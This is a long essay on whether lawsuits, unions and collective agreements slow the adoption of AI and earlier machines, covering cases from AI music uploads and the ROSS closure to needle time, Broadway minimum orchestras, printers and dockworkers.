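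The best running series on AI music output comes from Deezer, which detects AI-generated tracks as distributors deliver them. Deezer (2025) reported over 50,000 a day in November 2025. The count rose to 60,000 in January, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry*, and to nearly 75,000 in April, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*. Subtracting the AI tracks from the total implied by Deezer's percentages gives a rough count of all other tracks.

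| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of all uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

In October 2026 Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* reported nearly 90,000 AI uploads a day, about 80 percent more than eleven months earlier, when the record labels began settling with Udio and Suno. Udio's customers could no longer download their songs, but other people, or the same people using other software, more than made up the difference. The series shows no sign of a general slowdown, though uploads might have grown even faster without the lawsuits, and Deezer has a commercial interest in the subject because it licenses its detection technology.

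Listening to AI tracks has grown much less. They account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and up to 85 percent of those streams are fraudulent, generated to collect royalties. At that rate of fraud, real listening would be under half a percent of all streams. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. These rules probably do more than the lawsuits to limit the tracks' audience, although neither prevents an advertiser from using a generated jingle.

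### ROSS and Anthropic

One lawsuit did take an AI product off the market. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence in the spring of 2020, and that December ROSS announced that it would close in the new year. ROSS blamed the suit, which it called spurious, and said it had been unable to raise another round of funding and was running out of money. This is the defendant's own account, and investors may have had other doubts in a pandemic year, but it is plausible that few wanted to fund a legal fight with one of the largest legal publishers.

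ROSS closed more than four years before a court ruled that it had infringed, so neither damages nor an injunction contributed to the closure. The burden was the cost of defending the case while waiting for a ruling, which would be small for a big company but can force a start-up with a few months of cash to close. Lovo, the voice-cloning company, filed for bankruptcy while the actors' suit against it was still pending, although its records do not show how far the suit was responsible.

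Lawyers could still use AI for legal research after ROSS closed. The company arranged for its customers to move to Fastcase, vLex or Casetext, according to LawNext's *Legal research company ROSS to shut down* (2020). In 2023 Casetext launched a legal assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Thomson Reuters bought Casetext the same year for $650 million. Thomson Reuters had removed a competitor and later sold much more capable AI to the same profession. As the plaintiff, it was also a publisher rather than a displaced worker.

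The authors who sued Anthropic won a $1.5 billion settlement but did not stop any product. The settlement was less than 2 percent of the roughly $81 billion that the company raised in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. It added little to the cost of Anthropic's next model because the company can avoid the same liability by buying the books it scans.

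Lawsuits may therefore slow small AI companies far more than large ones. If a small company's customers move to a larger one, as ROSS's could, deployment hardly changes and the market becomes more concentrated.

### What studies of unions and works councils found

Economists have studied how worker representation affects older kinds of automation for longer than they have studied AI. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) explains that, in theory, representation can either slow automation or speed it up. An employer may invest less if it expects a union to demand a share of the gains once it has paid for the machines, or if consultation delays the purchase. But a union that raises wages also increases what the employer saves by replacing people. Representatives can also help by passing on what workers know about the job and by securing training that makes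 the machines more useful.

Belloc and colleagues first compared more than 20,000 workplaces in a 2019 European survey, about a quarter of which had a union, works council or similar body. After allowing for differences such as size, industry and country, workplaces with a representative body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use data analysis tools. On average, about 7 percent of workplaces used robots and 45 percent used data analysis tools. An earlier version, *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020), found a similar link with software-based AI. These results are correlations, and well-run firms might both adopt new technology and get on with their unions.

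The researchers therefore ran a second test on Italian firms, whose workers gain the right to set up a representative body once the firm has more than 15 employees. Firms just above that line should otherwise resemble those just below it. Representation raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 points and had no clear effect on robots. These results vary with the statistical method and apply only to small firms, but they do not support the idea that representation slows adoption.

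Germany gives workers more power over automation than the United States does. Employees at a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. The employer must consult the council on new technology, and the council can veto some dismissals unless a labour court overrules it. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched production workers there with similar workers in plants without robots, and compared the results for plants with and without councils. Works councils made production workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay at the plant during automation. The effect appeared only where employers could easily find replacements, which is where workers most need protection.

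Plants with works councils were no less likely to adopt robots. Among 187 first-time adopters, those with councils had about as many robots per worker as the others, but their share of large, fenced-off robots, which are usually more productive, was 17 percentage points higher. Their share of workers in training was 5 points higher before adoption and about 15 points higher around the time of adoption. Findeisen and colleagues stress that the plant comparison is descriptive, but it suggests that councils discourage automation that saves the employer little while displacing many people, without stopping automation in general.

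Other results point towards slower adoption. According to Belloc and colleagues, Genz and colleagues found in 2019 that works councils reduced the use of digital technology in German plants, except where many employees did physically demanding work. *Labor Unions and AI Investment*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, compared American public companies before and after unionization and found more cautious AI investment afterwards, especially where workers felt less secure. The AI investments that unionized firms did make were associated with larger gains in company value. The paper is still under review, its abstract gives no effect sizes, and it measures AI investment by the staff a company employs, not by the AI it uses. *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?* (2025), by Palagashvili and Sharfuddin for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, also associates American unions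 with lower investment and productivity.

*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) provides the closest European evidence on current AI, from surveys of 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all with works councils. The share using AI in regular operations rose from 50 to 62 percent in one year, while the number with a specific AI agreement rose from 4 to 31. Part of the rise in use may reflect changes in the sample, since AI use grew more slowly in most business areas among the 160 companies that took part both times. The results show that AI use can grow quickly where works councils have strong consultation rights, but without a comparison group of companies that lack councils, they can't show whether adoption would have been faster without them. About half of the works councils reported that management left them out of planning, introducing and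 monitoring new technology, so many of them never had a chance to slow it.

Some companies dropped AI after a trial, including 40 that abandoned a tool for their IT departments. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute these decisions to disappointing results, not to the works councils. In terms of the adoption rule, AI saved these companies too little to be worth adopting in the first place.

Most of this evidence concerns permanent staff whose employer wants to keep their skills. Film producers hire actors for each project, and a publisher can stop commissioning illustrators without dismissing anyone. German works councils mainly won job security and training, which would mean little to either group. The evidence on whether representation delays technology may apply more widely, but no study has tested for this effect among writers or performers using generative AI.

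### Could creative workers' lawsuits slow AI in general?

Some people expect lawsuits over training data to slow AI development well beyond the creative trades. The argument assumes that AI companies need copyrighted work to train good systems, that courts will hold much of this training unlawful, that the resulting bills or court orders will be more than companies can absorb, that companies will not be able to escape by training elsewhere, and that governments will let the rulings stand. All five assumptions have to hold, because a company could avoid the slowdown if any one of them were false.

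Much of the argument that these tools slow AI comes from the industry itself, as a warning to judges. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by a lawyer at CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, says that liability in the OpenAI cases could "affect, delay, or restrict" the development of AI. CCIA has a reason to overstate the danger, because it filed a brief supporting OpenAI and a judge who fears holding back useful technology may be readier to find fair use. Campaigners who want slower AI might welcome the same prediction, but their hopes are not evidence that it is right.

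OpenAI told a House of Lords inquiry that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted work. That is probably true, because copyright covers nearly everything people have written recently. But companies can buy or license much of this material, and after *Bartz* an American company has some reason to think it can legally train on a book if it buys a copy. Systems for coding or mathematics also depend less on novels and illustrations. A legal defeat for AI companies over pictures or songs could delay image and music generators but barely affect most other AI.

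Creative workers have not yet won a final ruling that training a chatbot is unlawful. A victory over OpenAI in New York would make that claim much stronger, although appeals could take years.

The premise about cost is the weakest, because large AI companies can pay. Damages for past copying are paid once. Continuing licence fees would raise the price of AI, but price is a small part of a client's decision. A court order to withdraw a model would be much more serious, but American judges do not issue such orders automatically. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), they have first asked whether money would be an adequate remedy.

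Each new licensing deal helps copyright owners show that unlicensed training deprives them of a sale, which weakens the fair use defence, but it also suggests that money would compensate them, which weakens the case for an injunction. A licence can also reassure cautious clients, as Suno's deals with the record labels may have done.

Companies may also avoid stricter copyright rules by training their models abroad. Japan has allowed copying for data analysis since 2019, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, so a company could train a model there and sell it elsewhere. Whether this works depends partly on whether other courts follow the Munich court or the London court on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. If they follow the London court, stricter rules in one country may mainly move training to another. Disney's suit against MiniMax shows that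 American copyright owners can still pursue a foreign company over what its product generates for American customers.

AI companies also ask courts and governments to treat training as a matter of national security. In March 2026 ROSS told the appeals court that a finding of fair use was "paramount" to national security because the American government relies heavily on AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). The court ruled against ROSS. The argument was poorly suited to a legal search company that had closed five years earlier, and it may be more persuasive from a company whose models the government uses.

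OpenAI made a similar argument to the White House in 2025, warning that China would win the AI race if American companies could not train on copyrighted work. Politicians have more freedom than judges to act on such a warning. Even if authors won in the Supreme Court, Congress could amend the Copyright Act to allow training, with or without payment, and it would have the strongest reason to do so if the ruling seriously slowed American AI companies.

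## How musicians' agreements on recorded and electronic music held up

Governments have overridden creative workers' agreements about machines before. In 1947 the US Congress outlawed the musicians' union fund that record companies were paying royalties into, and in 1988 British ministers set out to end a limit on record-playing that had shaped radio since the 1930s. Musicians faced replacement by machines earlier than most creative workers, and they tried two kinds of agreement. Some required payment when a machine replaced a player. Others limited how much the machine could play, or set a minimum number of musicians regardless of the technology.

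### Theatre musicians and sound film

Most American cinemas in the silent era hired between one and seven musicians to accompany the film. Sound projectors supplied the music along with the picture. The country had 140 of them in August 1927. By January 1931, 13,128 of its 21,993 cinemas had sound, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1931).

The musicians relied on contracts between local branches of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) and theatre owners, many of which expired every 31 August. In 1927 the players at the Grand Central cinema in St Louis demanded pay for the weeks when it showed sound films, since the owners had paid them for seven idle weeks the year before. The dispute spread, and somebody bombed a cinema across the river. In March 1928 the owners agreed to stop laying off whole orchestras. *Labor Troubles*, a history of the period,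 reports that seven musicians at the Grand Central then drew a week's pay for playing two or three minutes between films. The history relies heavily on a trade paper for cinema owners, which may have picked the examples that made the union look worst.

Other branches made similar demands. The New York branch drafted a rate of $200 a week for each musician during sound films and did not require anyone to play. In Seattle the union asked for 15 players where the manager had offered eight, and he closed the cinema instead. About 700 musicians picketed in Chicago for three days in September 1928. Variety (1928) reported that some of the smaller cinemas stayed open without music and others used mechanical devices. The strike therefore also showed owners that they could do without an orchestra.

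The musicians' gains did not last long. By August 1928 the union had renegotiated half of its 300 contracts, mostly at the old rates but with smaller orchestras. The St Louis musicians accepted five players per theatre and a pay cut of $13 a week, again for one year only. The terms expired without any court or legislature ending them, and owners who had bought sound equipment had little reason to renew them.

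The union collected 2 percent of its theatre musicians' pay, so its treasurer could count them. Their number fell by half in two years, from 19,780 in 1928–29 to 9,795. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics printed the loss as 9,885, but its own figures give 9,985.) The count leaves out the many small-town musicians who were not in the union, and the Depression probably caused part of the fall. But the losses were among musicians who only accompanied the picture. The Bureau found that sound had cost no jobs in the big theatres that put on live shows between films, where the audience came partly to hear the orchestra.

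In 1930 the union appealed to the public, spending more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements, many of which featured a sinister robot musician, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. Cinemas continued to install sound equipment despite the campaign.

Projectionists did much better than musicians for a while, because cinemas could not show sound films without them. Most cinemas with union contracts replaced one operator and a boy helper with two licensed operators. The union that represented projectionists and stagehands grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president attributed the whole increase to sound films. But the equipment soon became easy enough to run with fewer staff. When contracts began expiring in August 1930, many projectionists lost their extra staff, and those in New York took a 25 percent pay cut over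 two years.

### The recording bans and the royalty fund

By the 1940s bars had jukeboxes and radio stations played records, so one recording session could replace many live performances. James Petrillo, who became the AFM's president in 1940, believed records took up to 60 percent of live jobs, according to DownBeat (2024), though he had good reason to exaggerate.

Record companies could not make most records without union instrumentalists, so Petrillo forbade members to record from 1 August 1942. The companies expected the ban and had spent the previous three months stockpiling recordings. Singers did not belong to the union, so the companies could also record vocal groups without a band. Decca settled in 1943, but RCA Victor and Columbia held out until 11 November 1944. By then Petrillo had rejected President Roosevelt's appeal to end the strike.

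The union won a royalty on each record sold, paid to the union and not the musicians who played on it. The royalty started at a quarter of a cent a record, according to Motion Picture Herald (1944). The Music Performance Trust Fund, the successor to the original fund, gives the rate as 2.5 percent of the companies' gross revenue, but that can't have applied to cheap records, because a quarter of a cent is 0.7 percent of the price of a 35-cent record.

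The royalties came to $4.5 million between 1943 and 1947, a little over $20 for each of the union's roughly 200,000 members. The union divided the money among its branches according to membership, to pay for free public concerts. Bar owners and radio stations, who decided whether to hire a band or play a record, paid no fee, so the royalty gave musicians some extra work without making anyone less likely to use records.

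Congress responded with two laws. The Lea Act of 1946 made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed, pay a levy for using records, or limit its use of them. Leiter's *The Musicians and Petrillo* (1953) connects the law to a dispute at Interlochen, a music camp in Michigan whose student broadcasts Petrillo had stopped. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 banned most employer payments to unions, which made the royalty fund illegal in its existing form. It also barred unions from making employers pay for services that nobody performs, a rule that Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* attributes to the recording strikes. The idle pay that St Louis musicians demanded in 1927 would be hard to obtain legally today.

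Petrillo called a second recording ban on 1 January 1948, and it lasted until 14 December. The two sides then moved the royalties into a new trust, the Music Performance Trust Fund, under an independent trustee. The companies kept paying, and the money still went to free concerts. Congress had objected to the union's control of the money, and transferring that control to the trustee was enough to save the payments. The fund still exists more than 75 years later.

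The fund lasted, but it was unpopular with the musicians whose work paid for it. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), a critical account by the union's New York branch, says that most recipients of the original fund were part-timers who made their living outside music, and that many members in the big cities saw the fund as a way to get Petrillo re-elected. Recording musicians had given up work for about a third of the 1940s to win it. In the 1950s Petrillo also steered pay rises and fees for reused recordings into the trust. Los Angeles studio musicians formed a rival union in 1958, and from 1964 part of the royalty went directly to the musicians who played on the recordings.

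The bans had almost no lasting effect on the spread of records. They stopped new recordings by union instrumentalists, but jukeboxes and radio stations still had all the old ones. The trust paid for single engagements, which gave musicians useful extra work but could not replace a steady job in a dance hall or radio orchestra.

### Needle time on British radio

British musicians got a limit on how many hours of records a broadcaster could play, something the Lea Act forbade in the United States. The limit, called needle time, came from copyright. In 1933 a court held that a café in Bristol could not play records in public without the record company's permission. Record companies formed Phonographic Performance Limited (PPL) the next year to sell that permission. The BBC, then the only British broadcaster, had to buy a licence from PPL, which also limited the hours of records it could play.

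The Musicians' Union did not sign these licences, but its members made the records, and the companies feared a recording ban like Petrillo's. In 1946 PPL promised the union that it would gradually reduce the BBC's hours, pay 12.5 percent of its net income to the union on behalf of session players, and attach conditions protecting musicians' jobs to the licences it sold to other venues. The table uses figures compiled from the BBC's archives in *Negotiating needletime* (Cloonan, 2016). The fees also covered some regional, television and overseas use.

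| Licence terms from | Hours of records a week on the BBC's national radio networks | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 30, falling to 22 in the third year | £65,000 |
| 1952 | 22 | £70,000 |
| 1964 | 75 | £335,500 |
| 1968 | 82 | about £400,000 |
| 1978 | 127 | £1.1 million |
| Mid-1980s | 162 | £5 million |

In the 1950s the BBC's three national networks could play about three hours of records a day between them. After that the union agreed to longer hours in return for jobs. When the BBC got 47 more hours of records a week in 1964, it agreed to set up a training orchestra of about 65 young players, which ran from 1966 to 1977. Later deals guaranteed how much the BBC would spend on live musicians. Commercial stations, which began broadcasting in 1973, could play records for up to half their airtime, to a maximum of nine hours a day, and had to spend at least 3 percent of their advertising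 income on live music.

Needle time lasted more than fifty years partly because all three sides wanted it at first. Record companies thought that people who heard a record on the radio would not buy it. BBC managers believed in live music and had no competitor that could play more records. Williamson's *The British Musicians' Union, Musical Labour and Copyright in the UK* describes the union and the record companies as frequent allies in copyright campaigns, the union mainly to protect employment and the companies for profit. The arrangement also helped the union in 1980, when BBC musicians went on strike over a plan to close five of the broadcaster's eleven orchestras. PPL refused to let the BBC play extra records during the strike, and the BBC kept three of the five orchestras. The 2026 film contract similarly keeps producers from using some replicas during an actors' strike.

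That common interest weakened as pop music grew. From 1964 "pirate" stations on ships off the coast played records all day without a licence. Parliament outlawed them in 1967 and the BBC launched Radio 1 to replace them, but Radio 1 could play records for so few hours that BBC dance bands played cover versions of the hits and presenters talked to fill the time. By the 1970s record companies depended on airplay to sell records. A BBC radio executive complained in 1974 that the corporation was paying about £5 to play each record, while the companies would willingly have paid the BBC to promote it.

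The Thatcher government ended the limit. Godfrey's *Broadcasting of Records* (1988), a government file of letters and memos, shows that ministers disagreed about whether to break up PPL but not about needle time. The Home Secretary, Douglas Hurd, wanted a law against "the rationing of copyright material by quantity as well as by price". That autumn the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the competition authority, concluded that collective licensing was the best system available, but that PPL should drop its limits on hours and stop requiring large discotheques to employ musicians. The government accepted both points in December, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. A year later PPL had abandoned both practices, and ministers were planning a statutory licence that would prevent it from bringing needle time back, according to Hansard (1989).

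The payment continued, but it no longer went to the union. PPL had been giving the union about £1.3 million a year, which the union spent on musical events, loans and administration instead of passing it to session players. The Commission recommended paying performers directly. The Treasury minister Norman Lamont also wanted to end the link between PPL and the union because he thought the link was keeping musicians in the union.

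The number of jobs needle time saved is hard to estimate. Former union officials quoted by Cloonan said it created a great deal of work, especially for session players in London, but he notes a lack of research into whether records on the radio put musicians out of work. The BBC was the country's largest employer of musicians throughout, but its public funding and its own commitment to orchestras may also have contributed to this. Orchestral players gained most from needle time, while many pop musicians wanted their records on the air as often as possible.

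Needle-time limits slowed the use of records on legal radio stations, but listeners could still buy records or tune in to pirate stations. The limits helped create the demand that led to those stations.

### Minimum orchestras on Broadway

The Broadway contract of Local 802, the AFM's New York branch, set a minimum number of musicians for each theatre, mostly according to its size. By 2003 the minimum in the largest houses was 24 to 26. Producers could use as much electronic music as they liked but still had to pay the minimum number of players.

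The producers wanted to scrap or sharply reduce the minimums. They proposed a cut from 24 musicians to 15 and more use of recorded music, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Broadway showstopper*. They also prepared to keep shows open during a strike with "virtual orchestras", computer systems that play the missing musicians' parts. New Music USA's *Actors and Musicians Shut Down 18 Broadway Musicals* reports that actors on many shows had begun rehearsing with these systems before the strike.

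Local 802 struck on 7 March 2003. The actors' and stagehands' unions refused to cross its picket lines, and 18 musicals closed for four days. The virtual orchestras might have replaced the musicians, but the shows could not run without a cast. Chicago's cinema musicians did not have this kind of support from actors in 1928, because the actors' performances were already on film.

In the settlement, the union accepted minimums of 18 or 19 musicians in the 13 largest theatres. The contract ran for four years, but the new minimums were fixed for ten, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Broadway musicians end strike, cut number of players*. Local 802 AFM's *Broadway Musicians Take a Stand* says the mediator hinted during all-night talks that he would blame the union publicly if it did not agree. It also describes some members' lasting disappointment.

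If all 13 theatres had minimums in the old range and moved to the new one, each could drop six or seven players, or about 80 to 90 jobs in all. The new minimum also limited how much a producer could save by using a machine. Suppose a musician costs $1,500 a week and a virtual orchestra could replace ten of the 24 in the pit. Under the old minimum of 24, the producer would save nothing. Under a minimum of 18, the producer would save the pay of six players, or $9,000 a week, but nothing on the other four.

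The best argument against the minimums is that they tie the size of the orchestra to the theatre rather than the score. TheaterMania called per-theatre rules absurd for this reason, and a rock musical may need only eight players. To address this, the contract let a committee grant waivers to particular shows. The union could reply that without a minimum, producers would always find artistic reasons for a smaller band.

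The ten-year guarantee ran until 2013, and later contracts have kept house minimums. Broadway theatres, unlike dubbing studios, can't move to another city to escape the union. But the minimums apply to the theatre, not the show, so they don't carry over when a show tours.

American law is more lenient toward a minimum like this than toward pay for no work. In *NLRB v. Gamble Enterprises* (1953), an AFM branch in Ohio asked a theatre to hire local musicians whenever a travelling band appeared. The theatre did not want them, but the Supreme Court held the demand lawful because the union was offering real performances. A union can therefore bargain for more people than the employer thinks it needs, as long as they are there to work.

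### Paying for use and limiting use

A payment slows the adoption of a machine only if it comes close to what the machine saves. In 1986–87 British commercial stations paid PPL an average of £1.26 to play a three-minute record, or about £25 an hour. Suppose a station has to fill 100 hours with music each week and live music costs £500 an hour. The station will play records for all 100 hours and pay PPL about £2,500. Even if PPL spent all of that on live music, it would buy only five hours. The union's 12.5 percent share would buy less than one hour.

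If the licence instead limits the station to 50 hours of records, musicians could get the other 50. A fee would have to rise almost twentyfold to have the same effect. But the limit creates work only if the station fills the remaining hours with live music, and Radio 1 filled some of them with talk. A rule on spending or staffing avoids this problem, which is why the Musicians' Union kept asking for guaranteed employment when it allowed more hours of records. Broadway's minimums set the number of musicians directly, so they apply however the producer uses the machine.

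Payments were easier to keep because they cost the payers so little. When PPL lifted the nine-hour limit on needle time for commercial stations in November 1988, it asked for no extra money during a trial year. The record companies no longer wanted the limit, and the stations kept paying their percentage. The American royalty survived a hostile Congress for a similar reason. Listeners and broadcasters had little reason to complain about either payment, but the needle-time limits annoyed both groups.

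The two kinds of term also carried different legal risks. Needle time was open to challenge partly because rival companies had pooled their copyrights and restricted supply together. A music society would invite the same objection today if it licensed AI training on condition that the service limited how many songs it made. A union that negotiates a limit with an employer has more protection in American law, because the labour exemption from antitrust covers much of what unions and employers agree about jobs. It can still lose the limit at the next renewal, as many cinema musicians did in 1928.

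## How machine agreements in textiles, printing and the docks held up

English wool finishers went to court to enforce old statutes that banned a machine. New York printers and American dockworkers let employers mechanise in return for guaranteed jobs or income. East Coast dockworkers later won limits on automation as well.

### English wool workers and the Tudor statutes

Skilled men called shearmen or croppers finished woollen cloth by hand. They raised the fibres with prickly plant heads called teasels, then cut the fibres level with heavy shears. Two machines threatened this work. The gig mill raised the fibres with a rotating drum, and the shearing frame moved the shears mechanically.

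A statute from the early 1550s banned gig mills, and other Tudor laws limited the number of looms under one roof and required apprenticeships. By 1800 many clothiers (cloth manufacturers) ignored these laws. Wiltshire's clothiers brought in more machinery because they feared competition from Gloucestershire, according to the Tolpuddle Martyrs website. In 1802 shearmen in Warminster went on strike against gig mills, and arsonists burned down a mill.

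Other workers believed the Tudor statutes protected their jobs, according to Calderdale Council's local history, and from about 1802 they prosecuted clothiers who broke them. The clothiers asked Parliament to repeal the statutes. In 1803 Parliament suspended them for a year, and it renewed the suspension every year until 1809, so the prosecutions soon ended. Gloucestershire weavers complained in a February 1806 petition that clothiers had broken the laws "under the pretence of their being obsolete" (Hansard, 1806).

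The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) stressed how well the trade was doing. Yorkshire's output of broad cloth had risen from 190,332 pieces in 1792 to 300,237 in 1805, while the factories that small clothiers feared made no more than 8,000 pieces a year. The committee said it would have opposed restricting factories even if they had been spreading, because every man had a right to use his capital "without molestation or obstruction".

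These figures did not refute the shearmen's complaint. Officials counted the cloth at the fulling mills, which cleaned and thickened it before shearing, so the count could rise while fewer men did the finishing. The committee was also unwilling to enforce the ban on gig mills, according to the economic history *The Industrial Revolution*. The old laws did not cover shearing frames because Parliament passed them before the frames were invented. A Leeds manufacturer named Gott had already introduced the frames, and employers who used them needed fewer men. The film actors' definition of a synthetic performer has similar gaps today.

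The *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809* repealed the statutes when it received royal assent on 15 June 1809. Less than three years later, croppers in Yorkshire were smashing shearing frames. They took the name Luddites from machine-breakers in Nottinghamshire, who had begun smashing knitting frames in 1811. The loss of legal protection was one cause, but war had also damaged trade and raised food prices. The government sent troops, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

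The machines spread quickly afterwards. According to the historian E. P. Thompson, Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817, by which time 1,170 of 3,378 shearmen were out of work and 1,445 had only part-time work.

### New York's newspaper printers

New York's printers relied on a contract, and for years they had more power than the shearmen. Until the 1970s, newspaper printers set type in hot metal on Linotype machines. Freeman (2000) describes in *Working-Class New York* how Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, known as Big Six, controlled the work. Even the foremen were members, and publishers brought in new equipment only after negotiating with the union.

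Publishers wanted to run the machines from punched tape prepared elsewhere, and later to replace hot metal with computers and photographic typesetting. A strike and lockout closed the main daily papers for 114 days in 1962–63. The settlement strictly limited the use of tape, banned layoffs caused by it and gave printers a share of the savings.

The union's demand for a share of savings could keep a publisher from adopting a machine. When the *New York Post* wanted a typesetting computer, Big Six asked for half of the wages it saved, and the paper's owner, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the computer, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*. The publisher would have had to pay for the computer from the other half. Suppose a computer cost $60,000 a year and saved $100,000 in wages. The publisher would gain $40,000 a year without the payment to the union but lose $10,000 with it.

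These limits held for about eleven years, but they could protect jobs only at papers that survived. Four of the city's seven big dailies had disappeared by 1967, hurt by television and the growth of the suburbs as well as by strikes.

In May 1974 the *Daily News* showed that it could print two million papers a day without its printers, according to History of Information. That July the *News* and the *Times* agreed to an eleven-year contract with Big Six, the printers' union, that guaranteed lifetime jobs to 1,785 printers and regular substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*, according to the site's article *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Each printer also got six months' paid leave, and those who agreed to retire received $2,500.

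In return the papers could automate as much as they liked and did not have to replace printers who left. Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41 (Time's *New York Goes Modern*). The *Times* published its last issue set on Linotypes on 2 July 1978, so the change took four years even after the union agreed to it.

The number of protected printers could only fall. If one in twenty left each year, about 1,070 of the 1,785 would remain after ten years. Freeman writes that composing rooms became "ghost towns" within a few years, and the typographers' national union survived only by merging with the much larger Communications Workers of America. The guarantee did little for younger people who might have become printers. It also weakened the papers' other unions, because managers could now publish during a strike.

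The *News* could already print without its printers, but the publishers probably paid for a guarantee because they valued eleven years of labor peace and the freedom to use the machines as they chose. They also knew that the cost would shrink every year. Four years later the papers' press operators reached a similar deal after a strike, accepting a smaller workforce in return for job guarantees, according to The Harvard Crimson's *N.Y. Papers and Union Accept Basic Principles* (1978).

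### The West Coast docks

Dockworkers made the same kind of exchange in a much larger industry. Gangs of longshoremen used to load ships piece by piece. The first commercial container service began in 1956, using standard metal boxes that a crane could lift between ship, train and lorry. By an often quoted estimate, loading that year cost $5.83 a ton for loose cargo and about 16 cents a ton for containers.

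The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) sold its work rules before containers were widely used. Its *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) with the Pacific Maritime Association let employers change methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring unnecessary men. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employer could use its own number until the dispute was resolved.

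The employers paid $1.5 million plus $5 million a year for five and a half years, or $29 million in all. The money funded early retirement and a guaranteed number of paid hours a week. The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and only when new methods, rather than slow trade, reduced their hours. If the fund ran short, everyone's benefits shrank in proportion.

The deal saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history. On that estimate, the workers' fund received about 15% of the savings. Pacific trade grew so fast in those years that the longshoremen hardly needed the guarantee.

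The agreement almost certainly sped up mechanisation by removing rules that restricted it. Air Freight News (2023) also credits it with drawing container traffic to the West Coast, but the growth of trade with Asia would have favoured Pacific ports anyway. In the early 1970s, containers were the main issue in a strike that closed the coast's ports for 134 days. About 15,000 longshoremen went back to work in February 1972. The registered workforce was 9,619 in 1999, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Annual Report 1999*, although the two counts may not cover the same workers.

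West Coast dockworkers still have an income guarantee. In 2020 it was worth $1,793.60 a week to a qualifying worker in the top class (Pacific Maritime Association, *PMA Annual Report 2020*). Ports pay into its fund by the ton, so busy ports support quiet ones. Los Angeles and the Puget Sound ports paid most of the cost when work became scarce in Portland (The Daily Herald, *Portland dock work wanes but pay doesn't, thanks to union plan*).

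The union has found it hard to take back the rights it sold. In 2019, employers cited the 1960 agreement to defend modernisation at a Los Angeles terminal (Pacific Maritime Association, 2019). In a later contract, the union had little success in offsetting its earlier concessions on automation, according to S&P Global.

### Guaranteed income on the East Coast

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, resisted containers for longer. In 1958 its New York members refused to handle containers that non-members had packed away from the pier. In 1960 arbitrators ordered employers there to pay a royalty of 35 cents to $1 on each ton of containerised cargo, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972).

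Even a $1 royalty would have left employers about $4.67 of the estimated saving on each ton, so they had little reason to keep loading cargo by hand. Crew sizes mattered more. In a December 1964 deal, the union let employers cut the standard gang from 20 men to 17 by October 1967. In exchange, longshoremen who regularly reported for work would receive at least 1,600 hours' pay a year. The members rejected the deal and struck before accepting it in early 1965. The New York guarantee later rose to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year. The plan topped up wages and government benefits to the guaranteed amount, as Judge Mahoney explained in a federal appeals case.

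Containers made up only 3 percent of the port's general cargo in 1966, ten years after they arrived. Freeman attributes the slow start to the need for special ships and port facilities, though the union's rules on gangs may also have contributed. Much of the port's work then moved across the harbour to New Jersey, which had more land and better rail links. New Jersey's share of hirings rose from 18 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1989. The same union represented workers on both sides, so employers did not escape it by moving.

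The table combines Freeman's counts with those of the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor, the agency that New York and New Jersey set up in 1953 to license dockworkers. The counts may not all cover the same jobs.

| Year | Registered dockworkers in the Port of New York and New Jersey |
|---|---|
| 1953 | over 51,000 |
| 1964 | 24,605 |
| 1970 | 21,600 |
| 1980 | about 13,100 |
| 1995 | 3,568 |
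| 2012 | about 3,200 |

More than half of the jobs disappeared before containers had much effect, because the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor removed people who seldom worked from its register. The number of jobs then fell by another 85 percent between 1964 and 1995. Those who stayed earned an average of $64,294 in 1994–95, including guaranteed pay, according to the Commission's *Annual Report*. That was about two and a half times the 1963 average after inflation.

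The guarantee was weaker in other ports. In the South Atlantic it was 1,000 hours in 1973, worth at least $5,550 a year, according to Crenshaw in *Interpretation No. 248*. By 1984 Portsmouth, New Hampshire, had no guarantee. Shipping lines could move to cheaper ports, and Philadelphia's employers used that threat to win concessions (The Christian Science Monitor, *Behind the East Coast dock strikes*).

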